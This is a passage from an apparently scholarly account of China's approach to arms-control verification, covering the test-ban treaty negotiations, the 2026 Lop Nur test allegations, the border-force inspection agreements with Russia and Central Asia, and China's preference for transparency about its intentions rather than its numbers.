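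The chemical convention was probably easier for China to accept than inspections of its nuclear forces, because no member may keep chemical weapons. A state that complies has no arsenal whose size or location it needs to hide. Nuclear inspectors would examine weapons that China may legally possess and intends to keep.

### Biological weapons: support for a system that does not exist

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspectors or routine verification. China wants its members to negotiate a binding protocol with "an effective verification mechanism". China also nominates experts and laboratories for the UN Secretary-General's mechanism for investigating the alleged use of chemical or biological weapons, and has hosted laboratory exercises for the mechanism.

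Earlier negotiations on a protocol collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would endanger commercial and defence secrets. The collapse allowed China to support verification without opening any laboratories. Its real attitude would become clear only when negotiators had to settle which sites inspectors could enter and how much the host could conceal. Its support for verification is, however, consistent with its position on chemical weapons, where it accepted binding inspections under a ban that applied equally to everyone.

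### Former weapons plants as a test case

A proposed treaty to end the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons would bring inspectors closer to China's arsenal. China supports a verifiable treaty if the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva negotiates it. Outside experts believe that China stopped producing both materials for weapons by about 1990, although it has never officially said so. Inspectors would have to confirm under the treaty that the old military plants at Lanzhou, Heping, Jiuquan and Guangyuan were no longer making material for weapons.

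In *A Discussion of China's Nuclear Transparency Options*, a paper from the early 2000s, Zhang assessed what China might accept at these sites. Lanzhou was the easier case because inspectors could check that the old enrichment building was cold and silent, seal its switches and valves, and leave sensors on the machinery, all without learning much about past production.

Jiuquan was more difficult because the complex had also made weapon parts and assembled warheads. Zhang proposed managed access there, with limits on sampling. Inspectors could test waste to confirm that reprocessing had stopped, as long as they did not measure the total caesium-137 and strontium-90 in it. These by-products accumulate as reactor fuel burns, so the totals would help an analyst calculate how much plutonium China had made. China's civil pilot plant is at the same complex, so even a civil inspection there would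 raise some of these problems.

The paper predicted that China would accept inspectors at an idle plant before declaring a stock of warheads or weapons material, because uncertainty about the size of its small force still protected it. Zhang thought China would worry less about revealing the size of its arsenal once it had more mobile missiles and submarines. China has since deployed more of both but still does not declare its warheads or its military plutonium and uranium.

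## 1994–1996: China's position on inspections in the test ban talks

In January 1994 the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva began negotiating a ban on all nuclear explosions, including the underground tests that the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty still allowed. Inspectors checking such a ban might ask to visit Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site, so China had to state when it would allow foreigners to enter.

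China wanted a test ban treaty and promised in October 1993 to help conclude one by 1996, as *China and the CTBT Negotiations* (Zou 1998) recounts. But according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, China also wanted to continue testing, and together with France it prevented an earlier conclusion. China carried out its last acknowledged test, the 45th, on 29 July 1996 and then announced a moratorium. Three days after the test, its ambassador, Sha Zukang, told the conference in detail which inspections China would accept.

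### Peaceful explosions

China's first outline of the treaty, which Hou (1994) submitted as *Basic Structure of a Comprehensive Test-Ban Treaty*, was little more than a list of headings, including one for "peaceful nuclear explosions" for jobs such as excavation. In October 1995 China told the United Nations that the treaty must provide for on-site inspection but must not ban these explosions, according to the United Nations' *China's Nuclear Testing Will Cease with Enactment of Test Ban* (1995).

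Sha argued that a populous country with few natural resources should not give up a technology as promising as peaceful nuclear explosions. But a country that uses a nuclear explosive to move earth can also learn from the blast how to improve its weapons. Sha admitted that peaceful and military uses were hard to tell apart. Canada rejected the whole idea of a peaceful nuclear explosion.

On 6 June 1996 China gave way on peaceful nuclear explosions. The United Nations' *China Ready to Agree to Temporary Ban on Peaceful Nuclear Explosions* (1996) records that China would accept a temporary ban if a later conference of the treaty's members could reconsider it. The final text allows such a conference to take up the question, but members can reopen the ban only by consensus, so any one of them can keep it in place.

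### What could trigger an inspection

The negotiators planned a worldwide network of stations, the International Monitoring System, to record shock waves and sample the air for radioactive debris. All members would receive its data. A government with its own satellites and sensors might also detect something the network had missed. The negotiators had to decide whether evidence from these national technical means could justify sending inspectors to another country.

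For more than two years China opposed any role for information that countries had gathered themselves. In June 1996 its negotiator, Sha Zukang, accepted a supplementary role for it, as long as the information was technical, reliable, verifiable and lawfully obtained. He ruled out "human intelligence", which includes reports from spies. The Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Forty Third Plenary Meeting* (1996) contains his fuller argument of 1 August against a draft by the committee's Dutch chairman, Jaap Ramaker, which gave national information the same standing as data from the monitoring network.

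Sha objected that only a few advanced countries had national technical means, and that those countries would decide when to use them and against whom. The treaty's organisation would test and certify the monitoring network's stations, but nobody would check a government's own satellites in the same way. The draft treaty also did not define national technical means, so an accused state could not know what kinds of evidence it might face.

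China had earlier proposed adding satellites and electromagnetic pulse detectors to the international network, but it withdrew the proposal during the talks. The proposal suggests that Sha objected less to observation from space than to American control of the pictures. His complaint about unequal power had some basis, since most members of the conference had no comparable satellites and could not have checked an accusation based on satellite pictures.

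His proposed remedy was harder to defend. He wanted every request to inspect a suspected underground explosion to include seismic data that distinguished it from a natural earthquake. A small explosion might produce too weak a signal for that, and inspectors would be most useful in such cases. John Holum, who led the American delegation that day, said that a ban on explosions of any size needed at least the draft's modest inspection rules.

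### How many votes an inspection needs

The treaty's planned 51-member Executive Council would decide on requests for inspections. The Americans first proposed that an inspection should go ahead unless two-thirds of the council voted to stop it. China wanted to require a two-thirds vote in favour. Ramaker's draft required a simple majority, and on 1 August Sha formally proposed 30 votes as a compromise.

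| Proposal | Rule for a council of 51 | Members who could stop an inspection |
|---|---|---|
| United States, original | Goes ahead unless 34 vote against | 34 voting against |
| Chairman's draft, June 1996 | 26 votes in favour | 26 withholding a yes |
| China, August 1996 | 30 votes in favour | 22 withholding a yes |
| China, original | 34 votes in favour | 18 withholding a yes |

An abstention has no effect under the American rule but counts against the inspection under the other three. Governments that would rather not offend either side often abstain, so the choice of rule mattered more than it appears from the vote totals.

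Sha wanted a higher threshold because he regarded inspection as a last resort. He told the conference that inspectors should not come and go "like international tourists". China also would not accept the procedure for chemical challenge inspections, which go ahead unless the council stops them. Sha argued that a nuclear explosion can be detected from a distance and many of its effects last a long time, so the council would have time to examine the evidence before an inspection.

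Radioactive material from a nuclear test stays underground for decades, and drilling could still find evidence years later. Other evidence fades sooner. Xenon-133, a gas that can leak to the surface and reveal a recent explosion, loses half its radioactivity about every five days, and aftershocks around the underground cavity also die away. Inspectors therefore need to arrive quickly to detect either.

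As an alternative, Sha proposed that the number of votes needed to approve an inspection depend on the source of the evidence. A request based only on the international network would need 26 votes, one that combined network and national information would need 30, and one based only on national information would need 34. Pakistan supported the same thresholds. This system would have let the council act on a spy satellite's pictures, but the accuser would have had to persuade more members.

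### Protecting unrelated secrets

Sha spent much less of his speech on what a host could hide. He said China had become flexible about the size of the inspection area and the methods inspectors could use, and was ready for the first time to accept flights over the area. These concessions were substantial because inspectors in aircraft can see buildings and roads that have nothing to do with a suspected test.

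Other countries also wanted to protect secrets. Holum said the United States needed to know that inspectors would not subject unrelated facilities to unwarranted scrutiny, although he thought the draft protected the host more than necessary. Pakistan wanted an explicit right to refuse entry to any facility that demonstrably had nothing to do with the treaty. The nuclear powers could agree on protecting secrets more easily than on the number of votes, because each might one day be inspected.

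### The bargain in the treaty

The treaty adopted China's figure of 30 votes out of 51. The Americans kept the provision on evidence, under which a member may base an inspection request on network data, technical information from national means, or both. Each case requires the same number of votes. National information must be consistent with generally recognised principles of international law, which resembles the condition Sha had set in June. He had demanded that the text expressly exclude espionage, but it does not.

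According to CAPSS (2026), an Indian research centre on air power and strategy, he remained dissatisfied after the treaty's adoption and complained that it put national means on a par with the international network. He also regretted that it contained no pledge against first use. Zou nevertheless presents the text as balanced and the best achievable result. The conference could not approve it by consensus because India objected, so the UN General Assembly adopted it in September 1996.

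Article IV of the treaty and its protocol set out what would happen after a suspicious signal. Suppose the treaty is in force and seismic stations record a weak tremor in a desert valley in China. Another member suspects a nuclear test and asks for an inspection. The head of the treaty's organisation must pass the request to China within six hours and ask for an explanation. China has 72 hours to provide one, and replies that an old mine collapsed.

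If the accusing state is not satisfied, the Executive Council must vote within 96 hours of receiving the request for an inspection. Approval requires 30 of the council's 51 members, so a request with 29 votes in favour, four against and 18 abstentions would fail. If the request is approved, the inspection team must reach its point of entry into China within six days of the request. The team may have up to 40 members in the country, or more during drilling, and none may be a citizen of China or the accusing state.

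The team may search one continuous area of up to 1,000 square kilometres, no more than 50 kilometres across. It starts by flying over the valley, taking photographs, measuring radiation, collecting samples and setting out instruments to detect aftershocks. It must report its progress within 25 days of the vote, and work then continues unless 26 council members vote to end it. In the second stage the team can use magnetic surveys and ground-penetrating radar to look for a cavity. If it finds one, it may ask to drill for radioactive samples, but 26 members must vote in favour before it can drill.

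China can protect secrets through managed access, much as it can under the Chemical Weapons Convention. It may also declare restricted sites of up to four square kilometres each and 50 square kilometres in total, which is one-twentieth of the largest area an inspection may cover. The inspection must end within 60 days of the vote, though a majority of the council can grant up to 70 more. The inspectors report what they found, and the member states judge whether China broke the treaty.

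These rules give China considerable protection against frivolous requests, but it could not veto an inspection that 30 members had approved. It could not withdraw a suspected test site from inspection, although it can withdraw a civil reactor.

### Signature without ratification

China signed the treaty on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature, but has never ratified it. Official statements have long suggested that ratification would follow. In the Foreign Ministry's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2010), China promised to "continue to promote the ratification" and to work for the treaty's early entry into force.

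The treaty can enter into force only after 44 named states ratify it, and nine ratifications are missing. China, the United States, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed. Chinese ratification alone would therefore not bring the treaty into force, but it would make Washington's delay harder to justify.

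China helped create this obstacle. According to Zou, China held out late in the talks on two issues, the possible abuse of inspections and the requirement that every state capable of testing join before the treaty took effect. Sha opposed a "waiver clause" that might have weakened this requirement. Pakistan also insisted on the requirement, while the United States preferred a different rule. The requirement kept China from being bound while India remained free to test, but it also prevented the inspection rules China had spent two years negotiating from taking legal effect.

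Preparations went ahead anyway, and by 1998 American and Chinese specialists were working on joint simulations of test ban inspections (Filarowski 1998, *Joint US/PRC CTBT OSI Simulation Exercises*). China also agreed to host 11 monitoring stations and a laboratory. In 2013 it began sending data from its stations to Vienna for testing, which the treaty's preparatory organisation, the CTBTO, called the first formal step towards certifying them. The organisation's head visited Kunming that year to mark the installation of a station that detects low-frequency sound, and announced that China would host a workshop on inspections.

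Progress since then has been slow. Global Times (2025), a Chinese state newspaper, reported that the Kunming station was certified only in October 2025. Certification work on the seismic stations at Xi'an and Shanghai was just beginning. A spokeswoman for the organisation told the *Wall Street Journal* in April 2020 that five Chinese stations had stopped transmitting data in 2018 and had sent it without interruption since the end of August 2019. China supplies this data voluntarily until the treaty enters into force.

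### The allegations about Lop Nur

In an August 2019 compliance report, the United States raised concerns about activity at Lop Nur but did not conclude that China had violated the treaty. On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, accused China at the Conference on Disarmament of carrying out a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory. DiNanno also alleged that China had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons.

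China called the accusation groundless, and its foreign ministry said Washington was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. The timing made this somewhat plausible. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno referred to that announcement just before he described the alleged Chinese tests. But a possible American motive is not evidence of what happened at Lop Nur.

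Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said on 17 February that a seismic station in Kazakhstan had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75 at Lop Nur, about 720 kilometres away. Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test* quotes him as seeing "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. He said the signal did not fit an earthquake or mining.

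The CTBTO was more cautious. On the day of DiNanno's speech, the CTBTO (2026) said that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear weapon test at the time in question. After Yeaw spoke, the CTBTO (2026) added that the network had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, but could not determine their cause from that data alone. The two statements are compatible because the network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and both events were far below that level.

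Independent seismologists could not settle the matter either. NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, identified a signal from the Lop Nur region at the same time. Its compression waves were strong compared with its shear waves, as expected from an explosion. Explosions push outwards in all directions, while earthquakes mostly make rock slide sideways. But Ben Dando, NORSAR's head of seismology and verification, said in NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* that the signal was weak and came from a single station, and that he could not rule out a natural event. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found that satellite photographs were also inconclusive.

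The Americans say China muffled the blast by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a method called decoupling. According to a 2012 study by the US National Academies of Sciences that Liang cites, decoupling in hard rock, such as that at Lop Nur, makes an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller. A 400-ton explosion could look like one of 10 to 20 tons. Explosions between 100 tons and one kiloton can help designers improve a weapon. But a tester could not be sure how much the cavity would muffle the blast, according to the same study.

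New Paradigms Forum's *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications* finds the American claims "highly credible", in part because decoupling is a well-known way to hide a test. Decoupling makes secret testing feasible, but that is weak evidence of a test on that particular day, because a small tremor unrelated to testing would also produce a small signal. Closer study of the recordings may help. The 500-tonne detection limit applies worldwide, but analysts can often detect smaller explosions at an old test site by comparing a new signal with recordings of past explosions there. In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (2026), the seismologist Kitov applies this kind of comparison to the date in question. He starts from three possibilities: the explosion was too small for the network to detect, the analysts missed it, or there was no explosion.

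Even a clear seismic signal would not prove that an explosion was nuclear, because a large chemical charge can produce similar waves. The United States set off such a charge underground on 30 September 2026 to improve its detection of small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026). Radioactive samples could show whether an explosion was nuclear, and the surest way to obtain them is to send inspectors.

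No government can request such an inspection today because the treaty is not in force. There is no Executive Council to vote on a request, and China has no duty to admit a team. If the treaty had been in force, the United States could have made a request soon after the event, but it would have had to win 30 votes on the evidence of a faint signal. It would also have had to choose which of the two events' locations to inspect, because the CTBTO's estimated positions are about 59 kilometres apart and a single inspection area can be no more than 50 kilometres across. The request would probably have failed by Sha's standard of August 1996, which required data distinguishable from an earthquake.

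China could still invite inspectors, and it has discussed similar measures with the United States. In September 2026, the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *WSJ: США ведут тайные переговоры с Китаем* relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that Washington had proposed radiation sensors and seismic instruments to monitor testing. In early October, CNN's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* cited a source who said that Chinese officials had first raised the idea of reciprocal visits to nuclear sites. The source said that the officials had discussed weapons laboratories and that the United States was also willing to discuss test sites. The talks were informal and preliminary. Sensors at Lop Nur would make a future test harder to hide, but they could not show what happened there in June 2020. Finding out would require China to let inspectors search for the site of the suspected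 explosion and drill there if they found it.

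## 1996–1997: troop data and inspections on the border with Russia and Central Asia

In April 1996, China signed a military agreement in Shanghai with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan, while its diplomats in Geneva were still negotiating over inspections at Lop Nur. The five countries signed a second agreement in Moscow a year later. Under these agreements, China gives its neighbours a yearly count of the troops, tanks and aircraft it keeps near the border, and their officers may enter Chinese bases to check the count.

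China and the Soviet Union began the talks in November 1989, according to FAS's *Mutual Reduction of Military Forces in the Border Areas*. After the Soviet Union broke up, four of its successor states took over its side of the negotiation. They still form one side, the "Joint Party", so each limit applies separately to China and to the four states together. Most of the rules cover a zone 100 kilometres deep on each side of a border more than 7,000 kilometres long. The negotiators divided the border into an eastern section, where north-eastern China meets Russia, and a western section, which runs along Central Asia and a short piece of Russia.

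### Exercises, notices and observers

The five countries' representatives at the United Nations published the Shanghai text in *Letter dated 13 May 1996 from the representatives of China, Kazakstan, Kyrgyzstan* (Qin, Arystanbekova and colleagues, 1996). On the eastern section, exercises in the zone may involve no more than 40,000 troops, and those with more than 25,000 may take place only once a year. On the western section, the limit is 4,000 troops or 50 tanks. No more than one regiment may fire live ammunition within 15 kilometres of the border, and neither side may station new units within 10 kilometres, apart from border troops.

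If Russia plans an exercise for 30,000 troops 60 kilometres from the eastern border, it must notify China in writing at least ten days ahead. The notice must give the purpose, dates and area of the exercise, and the numbers of troops, tanks, artillery pieces, aircraft and tactical missile launchers. Russia must also invite Chinese observers if China does the same for Russia. China may send up to six, who must keep to the places and routes that Russia sets. These provisions matter little on the western section, where an exercise large enough to require notice would already be illegal. But on either section a side must give notice when it temporarily brings 9,000 troops or 250 tanks into the zone from elsewhere.

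The Shanghai agreement let a government that was worried about something across the border ask for an explanation. The other side had seven days to answer, or two in an emergency, and could offer a visit to the place in question "at its own discretion", so neither side had a right to inspect. The Moscow agreement added that right and set ceilings on forces.

### The ceilings and how demanding they were

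The Kazakh law office Заң және Құқық, in *The ratification of the agreement between the Republic of Kazakhstan, the Kyrgyz*, reproduces the Moscow agreement and its protocols. Each side may keep the following in the zone:

| Category | Whole zone | Eastern section | Western section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army, air force and air-defence aviation personnel | 130,400 | 119,400 | 11,000 |
| Border troops | 55,000 | 38,500 | 16,500 |
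| Tanks | 3,900 | 3,810 | 90 |
| Armoured vehicles | 5,890 | 5,670 | 220 |
| Artillery of 122 mm or more | 4,540 | 4,510 | 30 |
| Tactical missile launchers | 96 | 96 | 0 |
| Combat aircraft | 290 | 290 | 0 |
| Combat helicopters | 434 | 434 | 0 |

The equipment figures leave out the border troops' own armoured vehicles and helicopters, which have separate limits.

The often-quoted ceiling of 130,400 personnel for each side is correct but excludes border troops. With them, each side may have 185,400 people in the zone. During planned changes of personnel, a side may also exceed the 130,400 ceiling by up to 35 per cent once a year, for as long as 90 days, which would allow about 176,000 troops besides the border troops.

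RFE/RL (1997) reported that President Yeltsin called the Moscow agreement a "breakthrough", but the cuts were modest. According to FAS, Russia was to reduce its forces in the zone by 15 per cent over two years, as part of a wider reform of its army, and the remaining troops could stay where they were. Jamestown Foundation's *PRESIDENTS SIGN BORDER AGREEMENT* (1997) noted the day after the signing that few details were public. Without a published count of Chinese troops in the zone before 1997, outsiders cannot tell whether China had to withdraw any.

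The western limits look tighter because they allow only 11,000 soldiers along thousands of kilometres of border and bar both sides from basing combat aircraft there. But an air base 110 kilometres from the border is outside the zone, and jets there could reach the border within minutes.

### Forces outside the agreements

Both agreements cover ground forces, air forces, air-defence aviation and border troops. They leave out a great deal:

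- strategic missile forces, which China and Russia each organise as a separate service;
- missiles with a range above 500 kilometres, because the Moscow agreement defines tactical missiles as those with a shorter range;
- strategic bombers, apparently, because it defines combat aircraft by their use against tactical and operational targets;
- ocean-going navies, although river warships have rules of their own;
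- weapons in production or used for research, and weapons passing through the zone within 15 days;
- everything stationed more than 100 kilometres from the border.

Reconnaissance and electronic-warfare aircraft are a halfway case, since the two sides report them but do not limit them.

China's nuclear missiles would be exempt on several grounds. Even if China moved an intercontinental missile to within 50 kilometres of the Russian border, it would not count, because it belongs to a service the exchanges do not cover and its range is too long. Russia therefore learns nothing about China's nuclear missiles from these exchanges.

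### Data exchange and inspection rules

The Moscow agreement requires detailed data on the forces it does cover. For every regiment, separate battalion and squadron in the zone, each side reports the unit's name and registration number, the formation above it, its geographical coordinates, its personnel, and its weapons by category and type. Each side also lists its weapons depots. The figures are due by 15 December and describe the position on 1 January. The data is similar to what the United States and Russia exchanged under New START, and includes the kind of information that China withholds about its missiles.

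Suppose China has declared a regiment with 90 tanks near the Amur River, and Russia wants to check the declaration. The Joint Party sends notice at least ten days before its team arrives, naming the site, the border crossing and the inspectors. China replies within three days. It may postpone an inspection of a declared site only because of force majeure, such as a flood. The team then compares the tanks and soldiers at the base with the declaration. China can designate a room or a piece of equipment as sensitive and restrict access to it, a form of managed access.

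Ten days is long enough to move surplus tanks elsewhere. A team might catch this by inspecting an area instead of a declared site. It can request an area of up to 16 square kilometres, no more than six kilometres across, and it chooses the coordinates.

While the forces were being reduced, each side could carry out three inspections a year on each section of the border. Since then, each side has been entitled to two per section, or four a year in all, compared with 18 under New START. The agreement names two districts, both Russian, that appear to be closed to inspectors. They are around Khabarovsk and Vladivostok, the largest cities in the Russian Far East.

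### Inspections in 2026

The two sides now routinely carry out the full quota of eight inspections a year, in four rounds, according to China Military Online's *China, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Tajikistan co-organize first round of border disarmament compliance* (2026). The first round of 2026 took place on the eastern section between 27 May and 4 June.

*中哈吉俄塔共同组织年度首轮边境裁军履约视察* (杜 and 楚, 2026), published in the Chinese armed forces' newspaper, describes a round of these border inspections. A nine-member team from the Joint Party, led by a Russian lieutenant colonel, entered China at Tongjiang and spent three days with a patrol-boat unit of a border defence brigade. Chinese officers briefed the team on the unit's location, camp layout and the number of personnel present. The team then looked at the equipment stores and barracks and signed a report. Nine Chinese inspectors visited an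 air-defence missile brigade at Birobidzhan, in Russia, and found its weapons, personnel and positions in line with the agreements.

The protocol allows at most seven inspectors and 24 hours at a site. Either the parties have since relaxed those limits, or the figures for 2026 include interpreters and time spent on the rest of the programme, such as discussions, visits to border towns, and sporting and cultural events.

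In August a Chinese team inspected a Russian rocket artillery formation in Primorye, the region around Vladivostok, according to Interfax's *Представители КНР проинспектировали объекты Восточного военного округа в Приморье*. The Russian military district said the inspectors had confirmed that Russia was complying and that the monitoring worked well. It had used almost the same words about the June visit, which Shi's *Chinese military team inspects Russian bases as Putin hails ‘natural allies’* describes, citing the Russian news agency Tass. The repetition makes the statement look like a formula, so it is weak evidence of what the inspectors found.

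None of these reports gives a number of soldiers, boats or missiles. Under the Shanghai agreement, neither side may publish the information it receives or pass it to a third party without the other's consent, and this restriction continues even if the agreement ends. The secrecy probably made it easier for China to take part, but it also means outsiders can confirm that inspections happen without being able to judge how accurate the declarations are or know whether an inspector has ever found a discrepancy.

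The Shanghai agreement has no end date, though either side can leave with six months' notice. The Moscow agreement was to run until 31 December 2020 and then renew automatically every five years unless one side objected, so it would have renewed at the end of 2020 and again at the end of 2025. Both are evidently still in force, since the 2026 inspections took place under both. In April 2026 the foreign minister, Wang Yi, sent the group that supervises them a letter congratulating it on the Shanghai agreement's thirtieth anniversary and promised that China would continue to uphold both agreements (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Wang Yi Sends Congratulatory Letter on the 30th Anniversary*, 2026).

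### Why China agreed

China and the Joint Party had to observe the same ceilings, fill in the same tables and accept the same number of inspections. China's usual objection in nuclear talks, that its forces are much smaller, did not apply to a border zone where each side could have up to 3,900 tanks.

Secrets about troops near the border were also less valuable than secrets about nuclear missiles. A tank regiment in a permanent garrison is hard to hide from satellites, and if China lost one in a surprise attack, it still had a large army beyond the zone. Its few nuclear missiles still depended on concealment to survive such an attack.

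By the time China accepted inspectors, it had also settled most of the border. It signed a treaty on the eastern section with the Soviet Union on 16 May 1991. The peace agreements database PA-X reproduces the text as *中华人民共和国和苏维埃社会主义共和国联盟关于中苏国界东段的协定* (1991). Russian and Chinese surveyors then spent seven years marking the line and put up more than 2,000 border signs, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *RUSSIAN-CHINESE BORDER IS MARKED*. A zone measured from the border is difficult to define if the two sides disagree about where the border is. Where part of the southern border remained unsettled, the negotiators of the Moscow agreement apparently drew no zone and left the situation as it was.

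China had little reason to expect an attack from these neighbours. Jamestown Foundation's *MOSCOW VERSUS THE FAR EAST ON RUSSO-CHINESE BORDER* reports that Alexander Panov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, called the Shanghai agreement a de facto non-aggression pact. The agreements also brought a political gain. Russia was looking for partners as NATO prepared to expand, and Los Angeles Times' *China-Russia Border Pact Approved* (1997), an Associated Press report, presents the Moscow agreement partly as a response to that expansion. President Jiang Zemin described the agreement as a step toward a "security model that differs from the Cold War mentality".

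Good relations do not fully explain China's decisions about military transparency. China opened the talks in 1989, twenty years after the fighting on Zhenbao, while the Soviet Union was still much stronger militarily. Although China trusted Russia enough in 1997 to admit its officers to army bases, it did not extend the arrangement to nuclear forces. Even its later launch notification agreement with Russia does not cover the size of its arsenal.

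### The weaker agreements with India

China made two similar agreements with India in the same decade. Singh, in *THREE AGREEMENTS AND FIVE PRINCIPLES BETWEEN INDIA AND CHINA*, counts both among the foundations of military confidence-building between the two countries. The first, signed in Beijing in September 1993, committed them to peace along the Line of Actual Control, their de facto border, but left the methods of verification to later consultations. The second, signed in New Delhi in November 1996, dealt with military activity near the line.

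The second agreement, as printed in Rediff's *The Historic Treaty*, opens with a promise that neither country's forces near the line will attack the other. The wording is close to that of the Shanghai agreement, which China had reached with its northern neighbours seven months earlier. The second agreement also restricts large exercises and combat aircraft flights near the line, but it sets no numerical ceilings on forces. The two governments were to negotiate ceilings later and exchange data on the forces they would reduce. Neither side gained the right to inspect the other's bases.

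The border is the most obvious reason for the difference. India and China disagree about where the line runs in several places, and the 1996 agreement acknowledges that some of its provisions depend on a common understanding of the line. The two countries had fought a war over the border in 1962 and had no settlement comparable to the Soviet–Chinese treaty of 1991. As on the Russian border, the duties would have been reciprocal and the forces conventional, so those two conditions were not enough to produce inspections. A settled border and a friendlier neighbour probably both mattered, but the two cases cannot show which mattered more, because China had both with Russia and neither with India.

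## 1995–2018: openness about intentions instead of numbers

In the 1990s China told Russia where its army regiments were stationed near their shared border, but it told nobody how many nuclear missiles it had. It explained its nuclear policy instead. The government published a white paper on arms control in 1995, and by November 2025 China's State Council Information Office counted two white papers on arms control and ten on national defence. The white paper of 2000, which Zhang quotes, claimed that China had "a small but effective nuclear counterattacking force" that would retaliate against any nuclear attack, but it did not say how small the force was.

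### The doctrine

Chinese officials had worked out the principles before the first white paper. In 1991 they told the UN Disarmament Commission that transparency should improve international security without making any state less secure, and that states should contribute to it voluntarily. Two years later Peng Qingyuan, a member of China's legislature, told a parliamentary conference in New Delhi that the countries with the largest and most advanced arsenals were obliged to disclose their weapons and deployments first.

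Wu Riqiang, a missile designer turned political scientist, collects these statements in his chapter of Li and Zhao's edited volume. He also cites Major General Qian Lihua of the defence ministry, who in October 2009 called openness about strategic intent the most important kind. Qian added that military transparency depends on mutual trust, and that American arms sales to Taiwan and surveillance off China's coast had damaged that trust.

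China's current wording, from its white paper of November 2025, is that nuclear transparency should be "conducive to strategic mutual trust", take account of each country's security, and be practised "voluntarily in accordance with their national conditions". China could use any of these conditions to refuse a US request for a warhead count, answering that trust was too low, that its force was too small to expose, or that it did not wish to volunteer. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, interprets the passage as a rejection of calls for more openness about capabilities and locations.

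Chinese scholars defend the ranking by arguing that the United States worries a great deal about North Korea's nuclear weapons but not about Britain's, so the relationship must matter more than the count. The comparison shows that numbers alone do not make a threat. It is less helpful for two governments that distrust each other's promises, because each has to consider what the other could do if it broke them. Western scholars whom Wu cites similarly argue that a country needs years to transform its forces but can change its intentions quickly or lie about them.

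Li Bin, the volume's co-editor, adds that American analysts look for an enemy and measure its capability and intent, while Chinese analysts look for situations that would leave China vulnerable, such as falling behind in a technology. China may therefore develop a weapon just to keep up. In the 1980s it mastered the neutron bomb, which kills mainly by radiation, but never deployed it. Wu argues that when Americans ask what a new Chinese weapon is for, they may get no answer because the government has not yet decided.

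That plausibly explains some of the silence, but it weakens the doctrine, since a government cannot be open about intentions it has not formed. Wu concedes that official publications hardly mention future nuclear plans and that China lacks specific principles for deciding the size of its arsenal.

Fan Jishe, then at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, gives a more practical explanation in *China's Nuclear Policy* (2013) for why China discloses less than the United States. He argues that Washington discloses as much as it does partly because American taxpayers demand it and partly because treaties with Russia required it, and that secrecy about capabilities helps protect a small force on low alert.

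### How a hidden number could deter

Zhang calls this "quantitative ambiguity". When he wrote, in the early 2000s, outsiders thought only about 20 Chinese missiles could reach the United States. An attacker might destroy all of these before crews could fuel them, but could not be sure there were no others.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that an attacker has located 20 Chinese missiles and has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. If the attacker also sees a 30 per cent chance that China has another missile that nobody has located, the chance of leaving China with no missiles falls to 0.36 × 0.70, or about 25 per cent.

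| Located missiles | Probability of destroying each | Chance of destroying all located missiles | Chance that no missile survives, allowing for an unlocated one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.95 | 36% | 25% |
| 20 | 0.99 | 82% | 57% |
| 300 | 0.99 | 5% | 3% |

Doubt about the number of missiles matters most in the second row, where a very accurate attacker faces a small force. The attacker would have good odds of success, but the possibility of one more missile cuts them by 25 percentage points. Against 300 missiles the attacker would almost certainly fail anyway, and the same doubt lowers the odds of success by less than two points. Hiding numbers therefore adds little to the protection of a large force.

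The calculation assumes that the attacker's weapons fail independently, which would be false if they shared a fault. It leaves out the possibility that China, if warned, could launch before the warheads arrived. It also assumes that one surviving missile is enough to deter, but the United States might hope to shoot down a few survivors. For this reason Fan considered missile defence the development most likely to change China's nuclear posture. The Diplomat's *China's Nuclear Modernization and the End of Nuclear Opacity* points to a second use of secrecy, because an enemy who does not know how many missiles China has cannot tell how heavy the retaliation might be, even if it expects some.

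### Hiding numbers and hiding locations

Publishing a total is dangerous mainly when the enemy has already found nearly all the missiles. In the example, an exact declaration would help the attacker know when to stop searching. If China declared 20 missiles and the attacker had located 20, the doubt would disappear and the odds would return to 36 or 82 per cent. But if China truthfully declared 21, the attacker would know that it had missed one, and the declaration would deter better than silence.

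Secrecy about locations protects a force of any size. An attacker that knows China has 20 missiles but can find only 15 cannot plan to destroy them all, however accurate its weapons are. China could in principle publish a total and still keep its mobile launchers hidden. Li Bin called this secrecy about locations "geographical ambiguity" and, like Zhang, expected China to come to rely on it.

Britain and France took this course with small arsenals. Each keeps at least one quiet submarine at sea, so each could publish figures for its missiles without helping an attacker find them. In 2016, Wu thought China could not copy them because its submarines were too noisy. Britain later stopped publishing figures for its operational stockpile, in 2021, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Transparency in Nuclear Forces, Fissile Material for Nuclear Weapons, and Nuclear Strategy/Doctrine*. *Truth or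 Dare* (Oliker, Stärk and colleagues, 2023) finds that nearly all states mix transparency with deliberate ambiguity, so the dispute with China is about how much it withholds.

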